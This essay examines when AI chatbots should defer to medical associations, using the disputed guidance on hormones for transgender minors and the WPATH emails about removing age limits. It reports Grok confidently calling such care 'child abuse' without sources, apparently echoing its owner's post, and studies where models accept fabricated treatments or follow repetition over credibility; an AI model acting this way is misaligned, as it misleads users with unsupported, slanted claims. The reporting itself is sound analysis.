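# When should an AI stop deferring to a medical association? The disputes over WPATH, AAP and Endocrine Society guidance

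## What is a medical guideline, and why do people defer to it?

Medical associations and government health agencies publish guidance on how to prevent and treat disease, and AI chatbots answer many health questions by repeating it. It usually matters little which body a chatbot relies on, because the main ones agree. But they sometimes disagree, and then the choice can change the answer, for example when a parent asks whether a 14-year-old with gender dysphoria (diagnosed distress over a mismatch between a person's sex and their sense of their own gender) should start taking testosterone or estrogen.

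A chatbot that relies on the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, will answer something like "usually not yet". The Society's guideline, *Endocrine Treatment of Gender-Dysphoric/Gender-Incongruent Persons* (Hembree, Cohen-Kettenis and colleagues, 2017), recommends hormones only after a team of medical and mental health professionals has confirmed that the dysphoria persists and that the patient can give informed consent. According to the guideline, most adolescents have that capacity by 16. It allows for "compelling reasons" to start earlier, but acknowledges that very few published studies cover treatment before the age of about 14. A chatbot that relies on the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) can't give a minimum age, because WPATH removed the ages from its 2022 standards. One that relies on the US health department, which calls these treatments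 "sex-rejecting procedures" and opposes them for minors, will answer no.

Any of these answers can sound authoritative, but the parent never sees that the chatbot has chosen whose judgment to accept without weighing the evidence itself. Accepting a judgment this way is deference, and whether it is sensible depends a good deal on how the guidance came about.

### The treatments

Medical transition means puberty blockers, hormones or surgery for gender dysphoria. Supporters call it gender-affirming care.

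Puberty blockers are injected or implanted drugs that stop the signals that trigger the ovaries or testes to make sex hormones. Doctors began using them in the 1980s for children whose puberty starts too early, and Dutch physicians reported the first transgender patient treated with them in 1998, according to Endotext, an online endocrinology textbook. Hormones (testosterone or estradiol, a form of estrogen) then bring on bodily features of the other sex, such as a deeper voice or breasts. Surgery alters the chest or the genitals. All the drugs are "off-label" for transgender youth, meaning that any regulatory approval they have is for other conditions.

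WPATH's standards classify puberty blockers as fully reversible, hormones as partly reversible and surgery as irreversible. "Fully reversible" refers to puberty, which resumes when the patient stops the drug, and doesn't establish that every other effect is reversible. Hembree and colleagues, who also call blockers fully reversible, list weaker bone mineralization, impaired fertility if the patient later takes hormones, and unknown effects on brain development among the main risks.

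### How a panel should make a guideline

In 2008 the US Congress asked for a study of how to make guidelines trustworthy. The resulting report, the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), sets out eight standards. It defines a clinical practice guideline as recommendations based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Many guideline makers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate evidence and turn it into advice. An international working group has been developing this system since 2000.

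Before a guideline panel reviews any studies, candidates for it disclose their interests in writing. The Institute of Medicine includes much more than drug-company money. Clinicians who earn a substantial part of their income from the treatment under review have a conflict, and candidates also disclose intellectual and institutional commitments. People with conflicts may serve if the panel cannot do its work without them, but only as a minority, and they should not chair it. This rule is hard to follow in a small specialty, where most of those who know a treatment well also provide it.

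The panel then defines its question by specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. For the 14-year-old, it might compare starting hormones now with psychological support and waiting, and the outcomes might include depression, suicide attempts, fertility and later regret. Panel members rate each outcome as critical or as important but not critical.

The next requirement is a systematic review, a study that finds and grades all the research on the question by a method fixed in advance. The Institute requires this review even in fields with little research, but a review that finds no high-quality studies still meets the standard.

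Reviewers then grade the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, or how sure they are that the measured effect is close to the true one. *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) describes four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which follow people who got the treatment for other reasons, starts at low. Reviewers mark evidence down for poorly run studies, conflicting results, indirect measures, imprecision or signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished. They can mark it up, for instance when the effect is very large. A treatment whose evidence is rated "low" may still work, but the rating means that further research is very likely to affect how much confidence the estimated effect deserves and is likely to change the estimate.

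The panel also needs one overall rating, which under GRADE is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. Outsiders easily miss that this rating depends on the panel's judgment about which outcomes are critical. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of preventive antibiotics for intensive-care patients on ventilators. Good trials show fewer infections, but the evidence on whether the practice breeds resistant bacteria is poor. From the same studies, the overall certainty is low if the panel calls resistance critical and high if it calls resistance important but not critical.

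The panel then writes a recommendation and grades its strength separately. Schünemann and colleagues define a strong recommendation to mean that most people in the situation would want the treatment and only a few would not. A weak (or "conditional") one means that a majority would want it but many would not, so the doctor has to help each patient decide. The strength depends on costs and how much patients' values vary, as well as on the evidence. By convention, panels write "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a weak one.

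That small difference in wording gets lost in summaries. Hembree and colleagues "suggest" puberty blockers for adolescents who meet the criteria, which is a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. But their abstract uses "we recommend", as does the summary for family doctors by Wilkes (2018), in *Gender-Dysphoric/Gender-Incongruent Persons*, which also omits the grades of the individual recommendations. A chatbot relying on either text would give firmer advice than the panel did.

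Before publication, the draft goes to outside reviewers, who should include scientists, clinicians, other organizations, government agencies and patients. The panel records in writing why it did or didn't change the text in response, and the public can also comment. After publication, somebody has to monitor the literature and revise the guideline when important new evidence appears.

Few guidelines met all these standards when the Institute wrote. It judged that the quality of guideline development had been "unsatisfactory and unreliable for decades".

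### Strong advice on weak evidence

Hormone therapy after menopause is the standard example of a strong recommendation based on weak evidence. For a decade, as Guyatt and colleagues recount, medical organizations told doctors to encourage it, largely because they believed it protected women's hearts, and many doctors complied. The belief came from observational studies with inconsistent results, which would have rated as very low certainty under GRADE. Researchers later ran randomized trials and found no protection and a possible increase in risk. If the organizations had made a weak recommendation instead, they would have been asking doctors to explain the uncertainty and let each woman choose.

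GRADE discourages strong recommendations when certainty is low, with narrow exceptions. Schünemann and colleagues list five situations that can justify one, and in all five the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. In the simplest, the patient may die without treatment and weak evidence suggests a benefit. In another, two treatments work equally well and weak evidence suggests that one of them causes harm. Aspirin for children with chickenpox is close to this second situation. Paracetamol relieves pain and fever about as well, and observational studies link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness. Doctors lose almost nothing by avoiding aspirin, even if the link turns out to be false.

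GRADE's recent revision keeps the rule. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) generally restricts strong recommendations to evidence of high or moderate certainty, and makes recommendations based on low-certainty evidence conditional "under all but special circumstances".

The Endocrine Society's guideline makes several strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, and they need careful reading. One recommends against giving blockers or hormones to children who have not reached puberty, because the panel placed a high value on avoiding harm. Another concerns hormones before 16, where the panel rated the evidence as very low. It strongly recommends that an expert team manage the treatment, not that treatment start early, so a chatbot would be wrong to tell the parent that "the Endocrine Society strongly recommends hormones at 14."

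This pattern also appears outside gender medicine. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations in US Medical Society Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations from 23 American societies. Of the 2,303 strong ones, 73% lacked evidence rated "strong". That figure overstates the problem because it includes recommendations on moderate evidence, which GRADE permits. Without those, the figure is about 40%, which is still high. Half of these had weak evidence and half had evidence with no rating. A strong recommendation on weak evidence therefore does not by itself show that an association is unusually careless. It is more useful to ask whether the panel gave a reason that fits one of the exceptions.

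### Who issues what

People use "guideline", "standard of care" and "policy statement" almost interchangeably, though the three make very different promises about what lies behind them.

A clinical practice guideline is supposed to provide a systematic review and graded recommendations. The Endocrine Society, which has about 18,000 members, published its first guideline on transgender patients in 2009 and replaced it in 2017.

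In a malpractice case, "standard of care" is a legal term for the care that a reasonably competent clinician would have given in the same circumstances. A guideline may serve as evidence of that standard but does not settle it. The Endocrine Society states that its guidelines do not "establish a standard of care". WPATH, however, uses the phrase as a title. The association began in 1979 as the Harry Benjamin International Gender Dysphoria Association, published its first *Standards of Care* that year, and published the eighth version (SOC-8) in September 2022. The title gives the document no legal force, and whether the contents meet the Institute of Medicine's tests for a guideline is a separate question. Even specialists blur the terms. Endotext, for example, refers at one point to the "WPATH and Endocrine Society standards of care".

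A policy statement is an association's declared position, and it need not rest on a systematic review. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for American pediatricians, with about 67,000 members, issues both guidelines and policy statements. It published its position on medical transition as a policy statement. That doesn't make the position wrong, but it means readers can't assume that a graded review supports it.

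Government bodies issue guidance too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, publishes the national schedule of recommended childhood vaccines. Its advisory panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), votes on recommendations, and the CDC decides whether to adopt them. The AAP publishes its own childhood schedule, which matters now that the AAP and the CDC disagree.

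### The ordinary case for deference

Nobody can check all the medical evidence. By the Institute of Medicine's figures, journals in one large medical database published about 5,000 new randomized trials a year around 1980 and 25,000 a year by the late 1990s. Qureshi and colleagues note that busy clinicians rely on a guideline's headline recommendations because they have no time to appraise the evidence themselves. Deference is a division of labor that lets thousands of people use, within minutes, the work a few others did over months.

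People also defer to guidelines because of the expertise behind them. A good panel combines people who know how studies go wrong with people who have treated the condition. Schünemann and colleagues point out that a clinician will rarely explore the evidence or think through the trade-offs as thoroughly as a panel does. They also urge panels to give advice even when the evidence is poor, because patients have to choose anyway.

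People also defer to guidelines because those who write and follow them are accountable. Panel members sign their names, disclose their interests and publish their reasons, so critics can find mistakes in their reasoning. Doctors who follow the advice answer to patients, licensing boards and courts.

Lack of time is the reason for deferring that applies least to an AI, because a model can read more in an hour than a doctor reads in a year. The other reasons apply fairly well, since a chatbot has never examined the child and has no license for a board to revoke.

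All of these reasons assume that the panel reviewed the evidence properly. If it didn't, deference spreads its mistake as efficiently as it would have spread good advice. Hormone therapy after menopause shows how widely such a mistake can spread. Distrust and delay also do harm. Expert recommendations on clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks came a decade after trials had shown that the drugs saved lives.

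In practice, an AI needs an authoritative default, a source whose guidance it gives as the answer unless it has a specific reason not to. The AI gives that source more weight than others but doesn't have to follow it, and can be open about its limits. For example, a chatbot that defaults to the Endocrine Society can tell the parent that hormone treatment usually doesn't start until about 16, and add that the Society's own panel rated the evidence for starting earlier as very low quality.

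## How do AI systems treat medical associations and health agencies?

An AI can come to defer to medical guidelines by default without anyone deciding that it should. Its training text includes them, its searches return them, and developers use them to judge whether its medical answers are correct.

### What models absorb from guidelines

A language model learns by predicting words in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) compared the training data of medical models released since 2023 and found that many had trained on guidelines. Very few had trained on records that link patients' treatments to their outcomes, and those were small systems that process health records rather than language. A chatbot has therefore mostly learned what experts wrote about how patients respond to treatment, while a doctor spends years of residency watching it.

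Models can often identify a guideline's recommendation without being able to name the guideline. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025, extracted 32,155 recommendations, and generated a conversation around each one. It tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. When given a conversation that applied a recommendation, the models identified the recommendation 71% to 90% of the time but correctly named its guideline only 4% to 30% of the time. When they had to write the reply themselves, they followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases. GPT-5 scored highest on both naming and following guidelines.

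This gap matters because a model that has learned advice without linking it to the association that gave it can't easily discount that advice when the association loses credibility. The test may exaggerate the problem, since a model could correctly attribute advice to the Endocrine Society and still get the guideline's title wrong. Tan and colleagues also left out consensus statements and position papers, which they considered less rigorous, so a document like the AAP's policy statement would probably have been excluded.

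Models also reproduce firm advice more reliably than doubt. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini without access to outside sources. The models were right on about 90% of questions drawn from the American Heart Association's structured recommendations, but on only about 60–70% of those drawn from systematic reviews or from guidelines written as ordinary prose. GPT-5 scored 79% on the most-cited reviews and 59% on the least-cited. When a review had found too little evidence to answer the question, GPT-5 gave that answer only 37% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain, because another model wrote the answer key and the researchers judged only 86 of the 100 entries they checked to be fully consistent with the source. Even so, the pattern means a chatbot could tell the parent of the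 14-year-old that the Endocrine Society suggests puberty blockers but omit the Society's own low rating of the evidence.

### Looking guidelines up

Many AI tools now retrieve documents before answering, which at least lets users see whose advice they are getting. Some retrieve little except guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid describe a component of AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, that searches only for guidelines and cites them in its treatment plans. OpenEvidence, a search service for clinicians, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare are also designed to cite guidelines and similar documents.

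Kaul and Khurshid argue that this makes for worse reasoning, citing the case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. One of her heart drugs, diltiazem, was making her feet swell, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. Her doctor recognized this chain, replaced the diltiazem and cut the furosemide. OpenEvidence, given the same facts, proposed more furosemide and called its plan "guideline-directed". Two of OpenAI's clinical tools also missed the chain. Guidelines seldom cover problems that one treatment creates for another, so a tool that reasons only from guidelines is likely to miss them. But a single case picked by critics can't show how often this happens.

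The law gives cautious developers a reason to accept such mistakes. Following a guideline can help protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, though departing from one does not in itself prove negligence. Kaul and Khurshid worry that answers based on guidelines will therefore be "merely defensible rather than accurate".

Models also tend to accept whatever they retrieve. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took questions about real treatments and the randomized trials that answered them, and replaced the treatment in both with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a ladder, or a poison. The nine models they tested sometimes recognized that the treatment was implausible without the altered trials, but mostly answered as if it were real when given them. Even when told to be skeptical, each model answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage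 points more often, on average, than it did for the real treatments.

The models' answers are partly excusable because the questions asked what "these studies" showed. Still, a model that accepts a ladder as a treatment is unlikely to detect that a guideline panel mishandled its conflicts of interest. The answer the parent gets could depend heavily on which body's document the search happens to return.

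### Guidelines as the answer key

Developers need an answer key to measure progress, and in medicine they usually get it from guidelines or clinicians. The two overlap more than one might expect. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 conversations started by medical professionals, with 1,135 grading criteria set by clinicians. Roughly 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions came directly from a passage in a guideline or similar document. By comparison, large studies have found that doctors' actual care matches guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time.

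Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians asked to grade an abstract case rely on official documents instead of using everything they know. The comparison is rough because the studies of actual care date from 2003 and 2012, and some of the shortfall they found was probably just poor care. But a developer who trains a model to do well on such a benchmark is rewarding it for following guidelines more closely than doctors do.

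Getting more clinicians to agree doesn't solve this, because they could all be making the same mistake. In the original HealthBench, an AI grader and two clinicians each judged whether 5,105 answers were factually accurate. All three agreed on 66.2% of them. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that even if the three were right every time they agreed, the AI grader's true accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2% to 100%.

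The document used to build a benchmark can determine which answers count as correct. Some developers have used drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which don't discuss off-label uses. Kaul and Khurshid tested this method using the case of a patient whose pancreatitis cleared up after treatment with an off-label drug. When told to check the answers against the label, Google's Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct. It changed its answer once it could also read the published case report. Medical transition for minors also relies on off-label drugs, so a benchmark built from drug labels and one built from the Endocrine Society's guideline could mark opposite answers correct.

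In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google team (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on conflicting guidance from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with separate US and international editions. They generated 731 cases in which the two editions call for different care and 630 in which the US advice had recently changed. Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence by 4.2 percentage points on the international advice and 4.6 on the updated advice, compared with 0.8 on the main set of 3,200 cases. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the right guidance than when they used web search.

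That test treats each edition as correct for its own region, which is reasonable when the disagreement is between regions. It doesn't help the parent, because the Endocrine Society and the US health department disagree about the same American child. The results are also averages over hundreds of conditions, so they can't show how Gemini answers questions about medical transition.

The same team found that AI advice also moved doctors toward the guidance. Nine primary care physicians wrote treatment plans for 200 cases, and the share of plans that fully followed the reference work rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw the AI's recommendations.

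### Which sources models favor

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines whether it matters who the sources are when two of them contradict each other and a model has no other information. The study tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from four families (Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3). They ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

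The researchers used fictional people, places, products and organizations to keep the models' existing knowledge out of the experiment. For each one, they changed a single fact, such as a date of birth, to something equally plausible. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. They also invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users to serve as the sources. Each model saw both tables and picked between the two answers. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers repeated the test with the tables in reverse order.

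The measure of preference is a difference between two probabilities:

preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute A to a government registry and B to a social media user, and the probability of A rises to 60%. The model's preference for the registry is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers average this difference over all the pairs.

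Every model favored information with a source over information without one. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which was the sensible choice, most models seldom chose it, and 11 of the 13 still ranked the sources the same way.

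Repeating an answer reversed the models' preference for the government over social media users. When two users gave the same answer in separate tables, all 13 models favored it over the government's, with an average shift of 34 points. The models were mostly responding to the repeated text rather than to the agreement between users. Showing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30 points, although no second source had agreed with anything. Listing both users above a single table shifted it by only 6 points, and the models kept siding with the government.

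Telling models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues got better results by retraining one small model and also prompting it to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference.

Schuster and colleagues did not include medical associations as a source or test the most capable models available. An association is neither a government agency nor a newspaper, so readers can't use the ranking to predict whether a chatbot would side with the AAP or the CDC. The models also chose their answers without step-by-step reasoning. Some of the deference was probably sensible, because a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's correct date of birth. But that doesn't show whether a health department is more likely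 than a specialist society to be right about hormones.

The result on repetition is more worrying for medical questions. Hospitals, charities and news sites repeat government statements and the associations' recommendations. Repeated endorsements are weak evidence unless the endorsers reached their views independently, but a model may treat each copy as additional evidence. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend any fixed ranking as a remedy. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that an individual is sometimes more credible.

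### Does marking for "false balance" reward deference?

Researchers who audit chatbots for misinformation often use scientific consensus as their standard of correctness. In February 2025 a team led by Nicholas Tiller, of the Lundquist Institute in California, put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers.

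The journal BMJ Open published the audit in April 2026. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% rated highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. They almost always sounded confident and refused to answer only two of the 250 questions.

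These figures are out of date, since every model in the audit is almost two years old. They probably also make the chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use, because the team worded its questions to push them toward bad advice. The marking scheme is of more lasting interest. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the closed questions had set answers that matched the scientific consensus. The raters also looked for "false balance", which means presenting claims with and without scientific support as equally valid.

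This marking is hard to fault for the questions the team chose. Examples in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* include whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for one's health. A chatbot that gave both sides equal time on 5G would mislead people. But a chatbot that repeated the official answer gets the same full marks as one that weighed the evidence, so in that sense the marking rewards deference, on questions where deference happens to give the right answer.

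On medical transition, the result would depend on what the raters counted as science. If they treated the associations' recommendations as the consensus, they could penalize a chatbot for reporting that the evidence is weak, even though the Endocrine Society's own panel graded much of it that way. If they used systematic reviews, they could penalize a chatbot for not mentioning the weak evidence. If they used the US health department's position, they could penalize both answers.

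### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models on one such document, which it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should hold calibrated beliefs, meaning beliefs as confident as the evidence warrants, even when they are "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy count as a breach of honesty.

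The passage covers both medical associations and governments, so it gives neither the AAP nor the CDC a privileged position. It allows Claude to give their recommendations weight, but not to treat them as conclusive. It doesn't specify how much evidence Claude needs before departing from an association's advice.

Two other parts of the constitution favor caution. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, not to share its personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though Claude may discuss the arguments. Anthropic also warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society. Medical transition is both a medical and a political question. The natural reading is that Claude should say frankly how strong the evidence is without giving its opinion on what the law should allow, but a parent's question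 can easily involve both.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The company reorganized it around five values, including honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). Models should be open about what they know and don't know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, which also reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully live up to the document.

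The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps a rule that models should approach questions objectively. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer one from what the person seems to want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the views of both supporters and critics, while the bad one takes a partisan slant without saying so. By the same logic, two parents with opposite politics should get the same account of the evidence on hormones. A hospital that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model could presumably still instruct it to answer from the AAP's perspective.

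TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version of the Spec, which described the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". That instruction can't settle a dispute over which sources are reliable.

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, telling federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That fits well with Anthropic's passage on calibration and would support telling the parent that the evidence is weak. Neutrality is harder to apply here, because the order lists "transgenderism" among the concepts it associates with ideological bias. The government would also be judging neutrality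 in a dispute to which it is a party. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a commercial reason to distance itself from the associations' position, whatever the evidence supports.

### When Grok broke with the associations

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has rejected the associations' position outright in at least one answer. PinkNews' *Grok claims gender-affirming care for trans youth is ‘child abuse’* reports that in October 2025 Musk shared a study reporting that fewer young Americans were identifying as transgender, and compared doctors who provide medical transition to minors with the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele. A user asked in reply whether Grok would consider this child abuse. On October 14 Grok answered yes, for both surgery and puberty blockers. It said that minors can't fully consent and that evidence shows "high rates of regret and mental health issues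 post-transition".

A rule like Anthropic's would allow an AI to disagree with the associations, but this answer would break it because Grok named no study to support its claim about regret and expressed no uncertainty. "Child abuse" is also a moral and legal judgment, which clinical evidence can inform but can't establish by itself.

One reply to a leading question doesn't show how Grok usually answers, or why it answered this way. But the reply's closing call for "therapy over mutilation" echoed the Musk post it appeared under, which had accused doctors of mutilating children, so Grok may have been deferring to that post.

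## Why did WPATH remove the minimum ages from its 2022 standards?

Two months before WPATH published its 2022 standards (SOC-8), the draft set 14 as the minimum age for hormones. The published version has no minimum age for hormones or for any surgery except phalloplasty, the construction of a penis.

By their own account at the time, WPATH's leaders deleted the minimum ages to stop the AAP from opposing SOC-8. A month earlier, they had downgraded the ages from recommendations to suggestions after Rachel Levine, then US assistant secretary for health, asked WPATH to remove them. Neither change followed new evidence, though there had never been much evidence for the ages.

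### How the emails became public

In 2022 Alabama banned puberty blockers, hormones and surgery for minors with gender dysphoria. Doctors who prescribe the drugs face up to ten years in prison, according to Fox News. Five parents challenged the ban in *Boe v. Marshall*. The state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, defended it partly by attacking WPATH's standards, and subpoenaed the association's internal documents. The US Justice Department had joined the case against the ban, so federal officials also faced requests for evidence. The department tried to keep Levine's records out of the case, but the judge ruled them relevant, The Advocate reported.

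A protective order at first kept WPATH's documents confidential. In May 2024 Alabama filed many of them as exhibits with heavy redactions. Some of their contents became public that June, when the court unsealed an expert's report that quoted them, and fuller copies followed in October.

The most important exhibits here are the Alabama Attorney General's *Defendants’ Summary Judgment Exhibits 186, 187 and 188* (2024). Exhibit 186 covers the contacts with Levine, Exhibit 187 covers the dispute with the AAP, and Exhibit 188 contains the request to delete the ages.

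These exhibits are genuine WPATH emails, but Alabama chose them to win a case. Most of Exhibit 186's 92 pages are blank, and redactions hide many of the writers' names. For many other emails, the public has only the quotations picked by two experts working for the state: the endocrinologist Laidlaw (2024), in *Supplemental Expert Report of Michael K. Laidlaw, M.D.*, and the sex researcher Cantor (2024), in *Appendix A to Supplemental Expert Report of James Cantor, Ph.D.*

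Their quotations mostly match the exhibits, but some of what they leave out matters:

- Cantor cites a phone call from Levine's chief of staff, Sarah Boateng, as proof of Levine's pressure. He omits the statement in Exhibit 186 that Boateng was speaking for herself and not for the office.
- Laidlaw quotes a worry that insurers might refuse to pay if SOC-8 gave no ages, and infers that the writer ignored safety. The writer was Marci Bowers, WPATH's president-elect. Laidlaw cuts the part where Bowers asks whether WPATH should be "less aggressive in lowering the age limits".
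- Laidlaw also reports that WPATH had received "a charge from the United States government" to finish SOC-8. In Cantor's longer quotation, a WPATH member wrote that a call with Levine "should be taken as" such a charge, which makes it the member's interpretation.

### The ages in the draft

Earlier editions of WPATH's standards included minimum ages, and the new draft lowered most of them. The table uses the draft's summary of the seventh edition (SOC-7).

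| Treatment | SOC-7 (2012) | SOC-8 draft, July 2022 | SOC-8 as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones | Age of majority (16 in some European countries) | 14 | None |
| Chest masculinization | 16 | 15 | None |
| Breast augmentation, most facial surgery | Not listed separately | 16 | None |
| Hysterectomy, genital surgery other than phalloplasty | 18 | 17 | None |
| Phalloplasty | 18 | 18 | 18 |

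The draft allowed doctors to go below any of these ages for "significant, compelling reasons". Patients who had reached the age still had to meet all the other criteria, such as lasting dysphoria and the maturity to consent.

The draft that WPATH posted for public comment in December 2021 included minimum ages. The committee approved its recommendations by the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously on proposed statements, often over several rounds. Each recommendation needed approval from at least 75% of the members, according to the journalist Singal in *Unsealed Court Documents Show That Admiral Rachel Levine Pressured WPATH To Remove Age Guidelines*.

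Some members wanted the standards to list minimum ages because they thought this would help patients under 18 get treatment. In a July 2022 email that Laidlaw quotes, one wrote that insurers would insist on 18 if WPATH gave no ages, and called this "the main reason to list the ages". So people on both sides of the later argument were trying to protect access to treatment, but disagreed about whether listing the ages would help.

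### Levine's request

Levine's department was interested in SOC-8 well before the ages became an issue. In August 2021 a WPATH member who was about to meet Levine wrote that the department was "very keen to bring the trans health agenda forward", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Defendants’ Summary Judgment Exhibit 185* (2024). Levine offered to help with a White House launch, according to minutes quoted by Laidlaw. In May 2022 WPATH's executive committee discussed sending her a full copy so that nothing in it would surprise her.

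The health official's comments were a problem because, as WPATH recorded them, they concerned politics rather than medicine. WPATH did nothing improper by asking for comments, since government agencies are among the usual outside reviewers.

On July 1, 2022, Boateng phoned WPATH. According to a summary that a WPATH official sent to colleagues that day (Exhibit 186), she praised the document but feared that listing ages under 18 would "result in devastating legislation for trans care". She wondered whether WPATH could remove the ages and perhaps put them in a separate, less visible document.

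WPATH's leaders mostly objected. Asa Radix, a co-chair of SOC-8, would not change anything unless the relevant chapter authors found new evidence. Walter Bouman, WPATH's president, wrote that "nothing is going to change in the SOC8". The next day he complained that politics always wins over "what is best for patients".

Then Levine raised the matter herself. According to a July 29 email to the group that wrote the adolescent chapter, she said in a video meeting that the ages, mainly those for surgery, would reduce access to care, and "She asked us to remove them." WPATH's leaders replied that they couldn't do that so late and proposed changing the ages from recommendations to suggestions instead.

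The seven people who wrote the adolescent chapter debated removing the ages in a private chat and sent the chairs a transcript. One disliked "letting the USA dictate international policy". Another pointed out that after the change WPATH could never say the chapter had passed the Delphi vote. A third thought they should rely on science and expert consensus "if we're being ethical". This person also couldn't see how removing the ages would help against bans, since WPATH would still be recommending treatment for minors. One of the chapter's two leaders answered that opponents would seize on the age of 15 for breast removal and ignore everything else in the guideline. In the end, the group was "largely in favor of a compromise plan".

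On August 5 WPATH wrote that it had turned the minimum ages into suggestions "following your helpful comments". The recipient's name is redacted, and Singal notes that it could have been an aide. But the writer thanks the recipient and "your staff" for a meeting on July 26, which fits Levine best.

This first change is the clearest case of political influence in the record, because WPATH itself gave Levine's comments as the reason. It also happened to make the wording more accurate, because WPATH's method reserved "we recommend" for high-quality evidence. According to the July 29 email to the authors, they had originally meant the ages as suggestions because they "had no evidence to recommend that".

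### The AAP's objection

WPATH planned to publish on September 6 with the suggested ages still in place. On September 2 the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ youth, wrote that the ages could have "disastrous consequences" for its work against treatment bans. The next day Boateng arranged a call between Levine and Bowers and also invited a White House official. Bowers told colleagues before the call that it would only restate WPATH's position. Exhibit 186 has no record of what the participants said.

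By September 5 WPATH had halted publication and was talking to the AAP. On September 6 Bouman complained that the AAP had not commented during the public consultation, and wrote, "I am getting the distinct impression that we are being set up" (Exhibit 187). But Bouman had already prepared a version without the ages, and wanted the support of other medical bodies "to increase our legitimacy".

The AAP explained its position in a September 8 letter signed by its president, Moira Szilagyi. Its policy was to recommend surgery for minors only case by case, with their parents' involvement and consent. Its experts had also concluded that SOC-8 lacked the evidence to justify its minimum ages for surgery. They also objected to passages on "social contagion" (the idea that peers influence some adolescents to identify as transgender), which they thought strengthened unsupported anti-transgender arguments.

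Szilagyi's letter asked for a meeting and stressed the two associations' shared goals, but it contained no threat. The threat appears in a September 9 email, in an earlier and more heavily redacted copy, *Exhibit 187* (2024). Its unnamed writer told colleagues that the AAP would not endorse SOC-8 and "would actively publicly oppose it". The writer also claimed that the AAP opposed all surgery before adulthood, but Szilagyi's letter allowed exceptions. The next day, SOC-8's chairs wrote more mildly that the AAP was "considering opposing it". The AAP probably did say something like this in conversation, but its exact words are unknown.

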